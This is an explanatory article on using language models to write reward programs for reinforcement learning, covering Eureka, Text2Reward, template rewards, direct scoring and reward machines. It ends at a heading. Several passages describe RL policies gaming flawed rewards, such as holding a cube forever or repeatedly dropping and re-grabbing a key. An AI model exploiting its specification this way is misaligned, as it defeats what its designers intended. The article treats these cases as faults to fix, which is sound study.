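# Turning natural-language goals into reward programs for reinforcement learning

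## What a reward program is and why goals are translated into one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the software that moves a robot arm, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and training changes its behaviour to maximise the total reward. A reward program is executable code that computes this number from what happened in the environment. Training uses no other statement of the goal, so even a goal that sounds clear in English has to be expressed as a reward.

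Writing that code is slow. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error. Since 2023, researchers have used language models for much of this work, writing the program from a description of the task.

For example, a robot arm at a table with two cubes might be given the instruction "stack the red cube on the green cube and let go". The simulator provides four variables: the positions of the gripper, the red cube, and the green cube, and a true-or-false value for whether the gripper holds the red cube. Any reward program for this task has to compute its score from those four variables.

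### States, actions and return

The state is a description of the environment at one moment, here the values of the four variables. An action is what the agent does next, here a small movement of the arm or an opening or closing of the fingers. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes this rule. A rollout is one recorded run of a policy, from the first movement to the end of the attempt.

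A good policy looks past the next reward to the sum of rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. This sum is the discounted return, and Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give its standard form, which in simplified notation is

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma, the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps late counts for about 0.37 now. An arm that stacks the cubes quickly therefore earns a higher return than one that dawdles, even if nobody wrote a word about speed into the reward.

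The simplest program for the cubes returns 1 when the red cube rests on the green one with the gripper open, and 0 otherwise. This is called a sparse reward because it arrives only when the task is complete. It is easy to write and hard to misread, but it is also hard to learn from, because an untrained arm moves mostly at random and will almost never stack a cube by luck. Nearly every rollout earns zero, so the rewards provide almost no information about which actions are better.

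A dense reward gives the agent feedback at every step. For example, the agent might earn a little for bringing the gripper near the red cube, more for holding the cube, and still more for carrying it over the green one. Adding reward for partial progress to help the agent find the goal sooner is called shaping. As Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) point out in *Code as Reward*, many different reward functions share the same best policy. However, an agent can learn much faster with one that guides it at every step.

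Yang and colleagues' survey is about training language models, but the trade-off it describes comes from reinforcement learning in general. Dense rewards give the policy more guidance, but they take more expertise to specify, and each added component is one more thing for the policy to exploit. Sparse rewards give it less to exploit and leave room for solutions that nobody prescribed, such as "Move 37", the famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, whose reward did not specify how to play.

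### The reward and the success measure

The reward that trains an agent can differ from what its designer cares about, and the formal treatment of that gap dates from 2010. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues began by asking why animals play and explore so energetically when neither activity immediately provides food or offspring. They defined a fitness function F that scores the whole history of an agent's life. Then they asked which reward function, in a large space of possible ones, would lead a learning agent to the highest expected F across a range of environments.

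Their first experiment used a six-by-six grid with two boxes. A closed box always held food, but the agent had to open the box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. Each meal added one to fitness. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, and the best one rewarded more than eating. When food was available throughout the agent's life, this function gave an agent that had just eaten 0.7 if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was. It also gave 0.1 or 0.2 to a hungry agent that had only got a box half open. Agents trained on this function ate more over their lifetimes than agents trained on the best function that rewarded only eating.

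The search included the meals-only rewards, so the winner was bound to do at least as well as they did. Some of the losing reward functions got agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents did not stop to eat.

Ma and colleagues carried the problem over to code. In their version the designer has a sentence that describes the task and the source code of the environment, and must produce a reward program R. Training on R yields a policy, and a success measure F (they keep the word "fitness") scores that policy. The aim is to find the R that makes

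F(A(R))

as large as possible, where A stands for the training procedure in the given environment: it takes in a reward program and gives back a trained policy. F comes in only at the end. The designer can query it by running a policy and scoring the result, while the agent learns from R alone. There is a small shift from the 2010 version, in which F scored a whole lifetime, clumsy early attempts included; here F scores the policy that comes out of training.

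In the cube task, R takes the four variables at one step and returns a number, thousands of times per minute of practice. F takes a finished policy and returns a single number, such as the share of 100 test rollouts in which the red cube still rests on the green one two seconds after release. Totals of R cannot show which of two reward programs is better, because a program that gives 10 points for gripping the cube will produce bigger totals than one that gives 1, even if the arm behaves identically. F can be used to compare them because it measures the policies they produce on the same scale.

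The same condition can serve as both the reward and F. For their 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, Ma and colleagues used a test of success as F and also trained agents directly on that test as a baseline. But this makes the reward sparse again, so agents receive zeros for long stretches. Someone also has to write F, and may leave out part of the goal. If F for the cube task omits "let go", a search over reward programs may well end on one whose policy gets a perfect score by holding the red cube in place forever.

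### From parsers to code-writing models

A system could also translate an instruction directly into movements, without a reward. Earlier systems for commanding robots did this, but MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) objected in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* that a sequence of actions that works in one situation often fails in another. If the green cube is moved ten centimetres to the left, a stored stacking motion sets the red cube down on bare table, while a reward for stacking remains correct. Their system learned from demonstrations to map commands to reward functions, and a planner then worked out the actions. They showed that the learned model worked in new environments and on a robot with a different set of actions from the one used in training.

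Earlier methods needed training sentences paired with complete reward functions. In 2018, Williams, Gopalan and colleagues reduced this work in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*. They showed crowd workers pictures of a simulated room before and after a task and asked for a command that would produce the change. Their parser turned a command such as "go to the chair" into a logical expression that is true when the agent is near the chair. The reward was 1 in any state where the expression was true and 0 elsewhere. During training, the parser kept a reading of a sentence only if it was false in the "before" state and true in the "after" state. On 2,037 sentences covering 23 tasks, it reached an F1 score of 0.82 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

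This worked within a small vocabulary of four spatial relations that the researchers had programmed by hand: in, near, to the left of and to the right of. "On top of" was missing, so the system couldn't have handled the cube instruction until somebody coded that relation. Every reward was also sparse, which suited a planner that already had a model of the room but would suit a trial-and-error learner much less.

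Language models that write code eased both limits. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to set the weights and targets of ready-made reward terms, and a planner computed the robot's movements from the result. They chose reward as the link between language and movement because people tend to describe outcomes ("robot standing up") rather than the torque on a hip motor, and because language models have seen little text about low-level robot commands. On 17 simulated tasks, the system reliably handled 90%, against 50% for a baseline in which the model called prepared skills instead. The baseline was limited to those skills, which the same researchers had chosen, so the direction of the gap is stronger evidence than its size.

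Later in 2023, researchers also dropped the ready-made terms. In *Eureka*, GPT-4 wrote free-form reward code from the environment's source code and revised it after training. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) likewise used language models to generate dense, shaped reward programs from a goal in plain language.

### Code, learned models and direct scoring

There are three ways to turn a natural-language goal into a reward. The first is to write code that computes it. The second is to train a neural network, called a learned reward model, on human or machine judgements to produce the score. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, for example, trained a network to serve as the reward function for language commands in realistic visual environments, and reported that its rewards transferred to new tasks and scenes. The third is to give each finished episode to a language model and ask whether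 the agent did what the user wanted.

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, tested direct scoring with a version of GPT-3. The prompt contained a description of the task, the user's objective (a few examples or a phrase), a transcript of the episode and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the negotiator Alice had been versatile. A parser turned the answer into 1 or 0, which the agent received as its reward. In a negotiation over books, hats and balls, the prompt needed only three labelled examples per style. Agents trained this way beat agents trained on a supervised reward model by 46% on average in how accurately they showed the requested style, and came within 4% of agents trained on the true reward.

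The supervised model had only the same three examples to learn from, so it was unlikely to do well. It needed hundreds more to match GPT-3's labels, and few users will label hundreds of negotiations. In a pilot study, ten people each chose a negotiating style and labelled three examples. When they rated how well the resulting agents matched that style, the average was 3.72 out of 5, compared with 1.56 for agents trained towards the opposite style.

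The biggest drawback of direct scoring is the amount of computation it needs. Suppose the cube policy practises for ten million steps and a language model needs one second per answer. Scoring every step would take about 116 days of model time. Scoring each 200-step rollout once would take about 14 hours, but then the reward is sparse again. Kwon and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem. They had limited resources for querying GPT-3, so they collected its answers to 50 proposals in one of their games in advance and reused them as the reward. This works in a game with few distinct situations, but a robot arm hardly ever visits exactly the same state twice. A learned reward model needs labels before it can be trained, and then one pass through its network per score, which takes more or less computation depending on the network's size. A reward program for the cubes needs a few lines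 of arithmetic per step, and the language model that wrote it doesn't have to run during training.

Code is also easier to read. An engineer can open the program, find the line that rewards height above the green cube, and change it, whereas a learned reward model is a mass of numerical weights. With direct scoring, the prompt is in plain English, but how the model gets from transcript to verdict is hidden. Venuto and colleagues add that a model's answers can vary from one query to the next. Even with GPT-3 at its least random setting, Kwon and colleagues found that shuffling which payoffs went with which moves in simple two-player games lowered its accuracy for most objectives. Models have improved greatly since GPT-3, and researchers now use them widely to score other language models' output, but Yang and colleagues still list sensitivity to position, a bias related to answer length and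 limited reliability on factually complex tasks among the known problems.

Code handles inputs less well than a trained network does. The cube program receives positions and one true-or-false value but no velocities, so it cannot distinguish a red cube at rest on the green one from a red cube passing through the same spot as it falls to the floor. A network trained on camera images might detect the difference from a few frames, and it would work on a real table, where no simulator supplies exact coordinates. Code can also process images to some extent. Venuto and colleagues had GPT-4 write scripts that locate objects in a picture and test whether a sub-task is complete, although the model often needed several attempts to produce a script that passed their checks.

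Direct scoring also depends on its inputs, since Kwon's agents needed a hand-written parser to turn each episode into text. It works better than code for goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as polite negotiation, which people can easily recognise but can rarely define mathematically. Code is much better for stacking cubes, where success depends on a few distances and whether the gripper has let go.

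The designer usually starts by stating the goal precisely enough that success can be tested, then writes a first reward program from the available variables. If the task's stages must happen in a set order, the program needs more structure than a single formula. The designer trains policies on several candidate programs for the same goal, compares the resulting policies by the success measure, and rewrites the best program. People who watch the rollouts add corrections for problems that don't show up in any measure. Checking the program itself can reveal faults before an expensive training run. If a policy scores well but still does the wrong thing, the reward program or the success measure needs correcting.

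## Stating the goal and writing a first program

The instruction "Stack the red cube on the green cube and let go" specifies an end state, but not how the arm may reach it or how long the stack has to last. An arm that shoves the green cube across the table on the way has followed the instruction, and so has one whose stack topples half a second after release. A person would fill these gaps with common sense, but a reward program rewards only what its code specifies. Before writing any code, the designer therefore has to decide on the end state, the means the agent may not use, and what must still be true afterwards.

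A short goal statement can specify when a task is finished and what must not happen along the way. For their own cube-stacking task, Xie and colleagues told the language model that the task is finished only when the upper cube is static and the gripper no longer grasps it. Their instruction for pushing a swivel chair to a target adds that the chair must not fall over. They also note that a user who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not think to specify whether it should pull the handle or the edge of the door. Either will open the cabinet, but pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot.

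The designer also has to choose numbers. In Yu and colleagues' tests of a robot hand, the instruction to lift an object to 0.5 metres became a check that the object stayed above 0.4 metres for one second. "Move the apple to the bowl" became a check that the two were less than 10 centimetres apart. These tolerances are reasonable, but the instructions don't specify them, and a policy that leaves the apple 9 centimetres from the bowl counts as a complete success.

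### How people's own goals look as code

People who invent goals for themselves do specify some of these things. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, placed online participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture. Each participant had to invent a single-player game with a scoring system, and could then play and revise it. The researchers translated 98 of these games by hand into programs in a small language they built for the purpose.

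Every program has a section of "preferences", which describe what the player must do, and a scoring section, which turns satisfied preferences into points. Some programs also have setup instructions, such as putting the bin on the bed, and a condition that ends the game. Within a preference, time words like "once", "then" and "until" link conditions such as "the agent holds a block". An interpreter reads the program alongside a recording of somebody playing, keeps track of which conditions the player has met, and outputs a score.

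Davidson and colleagues counted 126 distinct structures in the programs, and the five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences. The top three are enough to describe throwing a ball into a bin. Half of the structures appeared only once. The rarer ones often restrict how the player can reach the goal, for instance by fixing where the player must stand. In one game the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk, and two of the structures in its program appeared nowhere else in the collection.

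Participants also relied on knowledge that they didn't write down. For example, nobody proposed stacking balls or throwing the laptop. One participant did explain that a large beach ball should land on the bin because it was too big to fit inside.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that translating a goal into a program loses some meaning, because a vague description can have several reasonable encodings. They excluded six games as unclear or underspecified and two more as too complex to model. The 98 programs therefore show that code can express goals that were already fairly clear, but they are poor evidence of how often an everyday goal can become a program. The researchers doubt, for example, that "I want to do well in school" has an obvious program.

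They left a few rare conditions out of the interpreter because these were too complex to implement, and in those cases they preferred missing a real success to crediting a false one. The same preference is useful for reward programs in general. Designers have even more reason for it in reinforcement learning, because a missed success slows training, while an agent that happens to receive undeserved reward will learn to collect it again.

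### Filling in a template

If a few parts cover nearly half of what people ask for, a designer can build them in advance and let a language model choose among them. Yu and colleagues' system, Language to Rewards, does this by using GPT-4 twice, with a different prompt each time.

Suppose the user asks a four-legged robot to stand upright on its back feet like a human. The first prompt contains a form with blanks for the height of the torso in metres, its upward pitch in degrees, and the direction the robot should face, plus optional lines for each foot. The prompt also gives a few facts about the robot, such as that its torso is about 0.3 metres high when it stands on four feet and about 0.65 metres when it stands upright. The model returns the completed form, a plain-English description of the motion.

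The second prompt asks the model to turn that description into code. It lists the functions the model may call, shows one example of a correctly formatted answer, and sets rules, including a ban on inventing new functions. "Torso height 0.65 metres" becomes a call that sets a target. The reward that results always has the same form:

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here s is the state and a is the action. Each rᵢ, called a residual, measures the gap between some quantity and its target ψᵢ. The function nᵢ turns the gap into a penalty that is zero when the gap is zero, and the weight wᵢ sets how much the penalty matters. The highest possible reward is therefore 0, reached when every active term is at its target.

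In the standing-up example, the penalty is the square of the gap, and the default weights are 1.0 for height and 0.6 for pitch. While the robot is on all fours, its torso is 0.35 metres too low, so the height penalty is 0.35² ≈ 0.12. Its pitch is 90 degrees (1.57 radians) from the target, so the pitch penalty is 0.6 × 1.57² ≈ 1.48. Together, these two terms contribute about −1.60 to the reward, and this rises to 0 as the robot stands up.

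The researchers wrote the list of terms and chose default weights that gave the terms about the same magnitude. The model sets the targets and can turn off a term by setting its weight to zero. The robot hand had only five kinds of term, such as bringing one object close to another or turning a joint to a given position.

GPT-4 produced ten responses for each of the 17 test tasks, and the researchers ran each response 50 times. The system's overall pass rate was 90%, compared with 50% for ready-made skills. Because the pass rate takes the best of N programs for each task, it is better read as the share of tasks the system can solve than as the chance that any one program works. The system had a clearly higher success rate than the alternatives on 11 of the 17 tasks and was about level on the others.

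Yu and colleagues also tried having the model write the reward calls directly, without the form. When asked to open a drawer, the model often included a reward for the drawer being open but omitted one for moving the hand to the handle. The form for the robot hand makes that omission much harder because it begins with a required line about where the palm should go.

The planner that received these rewards uses a physics simulator to find a short sequence of good actions, carries out the first, and then plans again. Because the planner can look ahead, a reward that is good enough for it may give a trial-and-error learner too little guidance.

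In *LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (2023), Perez, Proux and colleagues wrote the parts of the reinforcement learning reward that all pick-and-place tasks share, such as a bonus for lifting the object and a penalty for taking many actions. GPT-3.5 wrote only the part specific to the task. The prompt consisted of a description of the environment, the task, the first line of the expected function with notes on its inputs, and guidelines for avoiding common errors. Perez and colleagues found that, with the models of 2023, splitting the reward this way worked better than asking for the whole function because it left the model with less complicated code to write.

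### Writing free code

Text2Reward, the system by Xie and colleagues, has the language model write the entire reward function. The prompt for the cube tasks introduces the robot arm and then lists what a manipulation reward usually contains: the distance from the gripper to the object, the difference between the object's state and its goal state, a penalty on large actions, and any extra constraints the task implies.

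The next part describes the environment as Python classes. A class is code that lists what a kind of object has and can do. The environment contains two cubes and a robot. Each cube has a position, a velocity and a function that checks whether it is static. The robot has a gripper with a measurable opening and a function that checks whether it has grasped a given object. Xie and colleagues chose this format because it is compact and because language models were trained on a great deal of Python.

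The prompt then provides background knowledge, including helper functions for rotations and advice that writing the reward in stages can make training more stable. It ends with the goal and an instruction to explain the task step by step before writing the function.

In one version, the prompt also contains a worked example. The researchers kept a pool of instructions paired with reward code known to work, and a separate model retrieved the instruction most similar to the new one. The researchers removed the expert code for the current task from the pool so that GPT-4 could not copy it.

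Finally, the system runs the generated code. If the code crashes, the system sends the error message back to the model, which tries again until the program runs. This cut the share of programs with errors from about 10% to near zero. In a separate count without this feedback, 13 of 100 programs failed when the prompt had no example and 10 of 100 when it had one. The most common mistake was using a property that belonged to a different class, and a few programs used properties that did not exist. Running the code catches these mistakes, but a program that rewards the wrong behaviour can still run without errors.

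Xie and colleagues trained policies on the generated rewards for 17 manipulation tasks from two public benchmarks, ManiSkill2 and MetaWorld, and compared them with policies trained on the benchmarks' expert-written reward functions. On 13 of the 17 tasks, the generated rewards matched or beat the expert ones in success rate and speed of learning. The comparison slightly favored the expert rewards because the researchers had tuned the training settings for them.

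Cube stacking was among the harder tasks, and no program written in a single attempt solved it reliably. With the first program from one run, the arm learned to stack the cube but never let go of it, and correcting this required human feedback.

### Why a worked example can hurt

The worked example usually helped. GPT-4 tended to add all its reward terms together at every step when it had no example, but divided the reward into stages when it had one. Its staged program for lifting a cube, for instance, rewarded height only while the gripper held the cube.

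The printed programs suggest that much of this came from close imitation. GPT-4's program for Pick Cube, written with an example in the prompt, gives a reward of 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp. The expert program for Lift Cube, a similar task, uses the same two numbers. Removing a task's own code from the pool does not prevent such imitation, because the expert code for a similar task may need only small changes.

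Imitating an example fails when the tasks differ in a way that matters. A robot can turn on a tap by pushing the handle from one side, and the program that GPT-4 wrote without an example rewarded any rotation of the handle. The program it wrote with an example follows the expert code for picking up a cube almost line by line (approach, grasp, then move), so it rewards turning the handle only while the gripper grasps it. The arm therefore had to learn a difficult grasp that the task did not need, and the version without an example did better.

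Xie and colleagues give opening a door as a second case, and attribute the failure to a missing reward term for the change in the door's position. This case is less clear, since their sample program for opening a cabinet door does contain such a term. The tap case alone shows that a retrieved example should resemble the new task in how the robot has to act, which similar wording does not guarantee.

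### When a template is better than free code

Xie and colleagues tested the template approach on their own tasks by adapting Language to Rewards for reinforcement learning. It could handle only two of the ManiSkill2 tasks, mainly because its reward terms describe each object by a single point. That is adequate for a cube, but with an office chair the robot needs to know where the surface is.

They then ran a fairer test. They removed every "if" and "else" from the expert reward functions but kept the individual terms, so that each reward became a plain sum, as in Language to Rewards. The sums did about as well as the programs GPT-4 wrote without an example on three easier tasks (lifting a cube, picking up a cube and turning on a tap), but failed on the three harder tasks. Since experts had written the terms, this suggests that the missing stages caused the failure. However, the experts had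 also chosen the weights with the stages in place, so new weights might have recovered some of the loss.

Free code is the better choice when the task has distinct stages, when the shape of an object matters, or when a term should count only under some condition. A template is better when a robot will get many short requests of a similar kind and the available terms cover them. It leaves the model less room for error and lets the designer fix a problem for every future request at once. When Yu and colleagues moved their system to a real arm, the planner's movements were too violent for the hardware, so they added one term that penalised fast motion, which the model could include with a single call. With free code, the model would have to write that penalty correctly in every new program.

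A template also suits a planner better than it suits a learner, for the reason given above. Free-form code is better for cube stacking by reinforcement learning, where the arm must reach, grasp, carry and release.

### How good a single attempt is with newer models

A bad first program can waste a whole training run, and in Xie and colleagues' experiments, training one policy on a ManiSkill2 task took between half an hour and ten hours. It therefore matters how often a model gets the program right on the first attempt. In 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of the open models Llama 2 and Code Llama on most of the MetaWorld tasks, but those results are now old.

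In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) report that the average candidate still fails. Their system receives a plain-language description of the task and environment, without source code, and also devises its own success measure. Candidates varied so much in quality that finding a good one took several runs. With enough runs, cheap models found programs at least as good as those from larger models. The choice of model may therefore matter less than it did in 2023, if the designer can train on many candidates. Since Cardenoso and Caarls gave their models less information than Text2Reward does, their failure rate may overstate the problem for a designer who can supply a full description of the environment.

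Difficult tasks were also still a problem with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method with earlier ones, including Text2Reward, using GPT-4o for all of them. On two long tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, the earlier methods succeeded less than 15% of the time, while the new method succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

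Zhang and colleagues changed what they asked the model to write. GPT-4o first splits the task into short steps such as "move to object" and "grasp object". It then writes a function that works out from the state which step the robot has reached, and another, Φ, that scores overall progress. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + bonus if s′ completes the task,

where γ is the discount factor. The agent earns reward for making progress and loses it again if the progress is undone. A known theorem guarantees that adding such a term does not change which policies are best, so a poor choice of Φ can slow learning down but cannot make some other behaviour optimal.

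Zhang and colleagues also gave the policy an encoded description of the current step, which could help by itself, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. Even so, a gap this large suggests that a model can do much better on a long task when the prompt asks for measurable progress in each step than when it asks for one reward function for the whole task. The results do not establish an upper limit on what models released since GPT-4o can write in one attempt.

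### Whether published rewards inflate the results

The benchmarks in these studies and their expert reward code are public, so a language model may have read that code during training. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of research on breaking long tasks into parts, argues that models should be able to produce variations on reward code for simulated robots because such code is on the internet. Having seen the code is not a drawback for someone using the tool, but it could make the results look too good to someone judging how well a model would handle a robot or task with no published code.

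Other tests of programming ability have the same problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, warns that test problems can overlap with the public code used to train a model, which undermines the scores. *When Names Disappear* (2025) looked for such memorisation by giving models familiar programs with new inputs and counting how often they answered with the old output from the published dataset. Models including GPT-4o sometimes did so. Replacing the meaningful names in the code with uninformative ones reduced these errors sharply, often to zero, which suggests that the names had been prompting the models to recall what they had seen.

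Neither of those works measured the effect on reward programs, so its size there is unknown. Text2Reward provides some evidence against simple copying. Without an example in the prompt, GPT-4's program for lifting a cube looks quite unlike the expert one. It uses different weights, measures distance differently and has no stages. Xie and colleagues also tested six movements for simulated walking and hopping robots, such as a front flip and waving one leg, for which they had no expert-written rewards. Policies trained on GPT-4's programs succeeded in 94 to 100 of 100 rollouts per task, although the researchers judged success themselves from videos.

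Looser forms of recall are still possible, and the published code has had more time to enter the training data of newer models. A direct test would give a model the same environment with uninformative names, or ask for an unusual variant of the task, such as resting the red cube against the side of the green one. If the programs got much worse than the added difficulty could explain, memorisation would be a likely cause.

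### A first program for the cubes

The goal statement for the running example can now be more exact. The red cube must end up on the green one, with its centre within 1 centimetre of the target, which is the point one cube-width above the green cube's centre. It must stay there for ten steps without the gripper holding it. The statement doesn't restrict how the arm achieves this, so a program written from it will give the same reward whether or not the arm nudges the green cube along the way.

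Without a velocity among its variables, the program can tell whether the red cube is at rest only by remembering where the cube was one step earlier. A counter called `steps_at_rest` goes up by one at each step in which the red cube is within 1 centimetre of the target, has moved less than a millimetre and is not in the gripper's grasp. Otherwise it returns to zero. For cubes 4 centimetres wide, a first program might be:

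```python
def reward(gripper, red, green, held, steps_at_rest):
    target = green + np.array([0, 0, 0.04])   # one cube-width up

    if steps_at_rest >= 10:                   # stable and released
        return 10.0, True                     # pay 10, end the episode

    reach = 0.3 * np.exp(-10 * np.linalg.norm(gripper - red))
    hold  = 0.3 if held else 0.0
    place = 0.3 * np.exp(-10 * np.linalg.norm(red - target))
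    return reach + hold + place, False
```

The function `np.linalg.norm` gives the straight-line distance between two points, in metres. At every step before the end, the reward is therefore

The reward is the sum of 0.3 · exp(−10 · distance from gripper to red cube), 0.3 if the gripper holds the red cube, and 0.3 · exp(−10 · distance from red cube to target).

Suppose the gripper is 0.1 metres from the red cube and isn't holding it, and the cube is 0.2 metres from the target. The first term is 0.3 × exp(−1) ≈ 0.110, the second is 0, and the third is 0.3 × exp(−2) ≈ 0.041, so the reward for this step is 0.151.

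If the gripper moves 5 centimetres closer, the first term rises to 0.182, so the arm gets immediate credit for approaching the cube. When the arm grasps the cube and the gripper's position matches the cube's, the reward jumps to 0.641. After that, the arm can increase its reward per step only by carrying the cube towards the target, which raises the third term.

The exponential keeps each distance term between 0 and 0.3, so no term can dominate the others, however far away the cube is. But it gives little guidance from a distance. Half a metre from the cube, moving 5 centimetres closer adds only about 0.001. If the arm usually starts that far away, the designer might replace the 10 in the exponent with a smaller number.

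The program runs, and each of its terms corresponds to part of the goal. But it has a serious flaw, which shows up only when someone adds up the reward for different behaviours over a whole episode.

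## Using reward machines and temporal logic when order matters

The first program for the cubes needed a counter because one reading of the four variables is not enough to tell whether a cube is at rest. Other goals need more memory. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch a key, open a door and return to where it started. The robot is in the same place at the beginning and end of the task. Unless the state records what happened in between, a reward program that reads only the current state has to score both moments equally.

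A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, but they cannot express every goal.

### What a Markov reward cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. One kind of task they consider is a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses such a task if all the acceptable policies, and only those, earn the highest possible return.

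One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states. For instance, a robot might go back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, pressing a left or right button in each room. It may press left in the kitchen and right in the hall, or the reverse, but not the same button in both.

Suppose the robot alternates between the rooms whatever it presses. Write K_L for the total discounted reward it collects in the kitchen if it always presses left there, K_R if it always presses right, and H_L and H_R for the same totals in the hall. The four possible policies then have these returns:

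| Kitchen | Hall | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | yes | K_L + H_R |
| right | left | yes | K_R + H_L |
| left | left | no | K_L + H_L |
| right | right | no | K_R + H_R |

The two acceptable returns add up to K_L + K_R + H_L + H_R, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Because the sums are equal, no choice of rewards can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones. But a program that stores the last button can do this in one line, by giving a reward of 1 whenever the new button is different.

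Adding memory also solves another of their examples, in which an agent on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is. A reward based only on the agent's position can't express this task, but one that also depends on the previous move easily can.

Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no Markov reward. Random sets of policies are not much like people's goals, so this doesn't show how often the problem affects ordinary instructions. They also gave an efficient algorithm that either builds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It needs a complete model of a finite environment and a list of the acceptable policies, but a designer who starts from an English sentence has no such list.

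The limit depends on what counts as the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that Abel and colleagues' result concerns rewards that are Markov in the same state space that defines the task. Adding memory to the state removes the limit in both examples above. Another option is a reward made of several numbers, which *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves can characterise any set of deterministic policies. But standard learning algorithms maximise a single number, so adding memory is usually more practical.

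### How a reward machine works

A reward machine adds this memory in a form small enough to draw on paper. It is a finite automaton, meaning a fixed list of stages with rules for moving between them, and it pays reward when the agent moves from one stage to another. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, define it as a tuple

⟨U, P, δᵤ, δᵣ, u₀, u_A, u_R⟩.

U is the set of stages and P is a set of named events, such as "the robot has the key". The function δᵤ takes the current stage and the set of events that hold now, and returns the next stage. The function δᵣ gives the reward for moving from one stage to another. The machine starts in u₀ and stops if it reaches the accepting stage u_A or the rejecting stage u_R, both optional. A separate labelling function takes the state of the environment and returns the events in P that hold.

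For "fetch the key, open the door, return to the start", the machine needs four stages:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no key yet) | has_key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ (key in hand) | door_open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₂ (door opened) | at_start | u₃ (finished) | 0.5 |

In every other case the machine stays where it is and pays nothing. Here is a run in which the robot goes to the door before it has the key:

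| What the robot does | Events that hold | Stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries the locked door | none | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| Walks back past the start | at_start | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| Picks up the key | has_key | u₀ → u₁ | 0.2 |
| Opens the door | has_key, door_open | u₁ → u₂ | 0.3 |
| Returns to the start | has_key, door_open, at_start | u₂ → u₃ | 0.5 |

The total is 1.0, the same as for a robot that went straight to the key. Passing the start early earned no reward because that event has no effect in stage u₀. The detour lowers the robot's return only through discounting. With γ at 0.99, a detour of 20 steps reduces every later reward to about 82% of what it would have been.

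The policy needs both the state and the stage as input. A robot at the start should head for the key if the stage is u₀ and for the door if it is u₁, so its position alone doesn't determine the right action. Adding the stage to the input makes the reward Markov again, and ordinary learning algorithms then work without modification.

A fuller machine would have a transition from u₁ back to u₀ for dropping the key, with a reward of −0.2. If a designer added the transition but forgot the penalty, the robot could earn 0.2 repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up again.

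A reward machine has limited memory because its number of stages is fixed. It can require three cubes in a box by using one stage per cube, but it cannot check that a box holds as many red cubes as blue ones if there is no limit on the number of cubes. A machine helps less with the two-cube task than with the key and the door, because physics already imposes most of the order. The arm can't release a cube on top of another before picking one up.

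### From temporal logic to reward

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for statements about a whole run instead of a single state. It extends ordinary logic with operators for time, including F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). The key-and-door task becomes

F(has_key ∧ F(door_open ∧ F at_start)),

which reads "eventually the robot has the key, and at that point or later the door is open, and at that point or later the robot is at the start". A safety rule such as "never hit anything" is G ¬collision, where ¬ means "not".

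If somebody else left the door open before the robot set off, the robot can satisfy both the first formula and the machine above by picking up the key and going home. The formula ¬door_open U has_key uses the until operator, U, to rule this out by requiring the door to stay closed until the robot has the key.

Software can turn such a formula into an automaton. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool named Spot to produce an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. The system then pairs each state of the robot with a state of the automaton and computes a controller from those pairs, without any learning. For reinforcement learning, a designer can treat the automaton as a reward machine and give a reward of 1 when it reaches an accepting state. A rule like G ¬collision has no moment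 of final success, so the sensible choice is to end the episode with a penalty when the robot breaks the rule.

A formula is either true or false for a run, so it doesn't specify how much the intermediate stages are worth. Parac and Ardon calculate these values from the machine alone, working backwards from the end with a discount of 0.9 per transition. If the key-and-door machine's only reward were 1 for finishing, stage u₂ would have a value of 0.9, u₁ 0.81 and u₀ about 0.73. The learner then receives extra reward for moving to a stage of higher value. This method, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged.

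### How well models translate English into formulas

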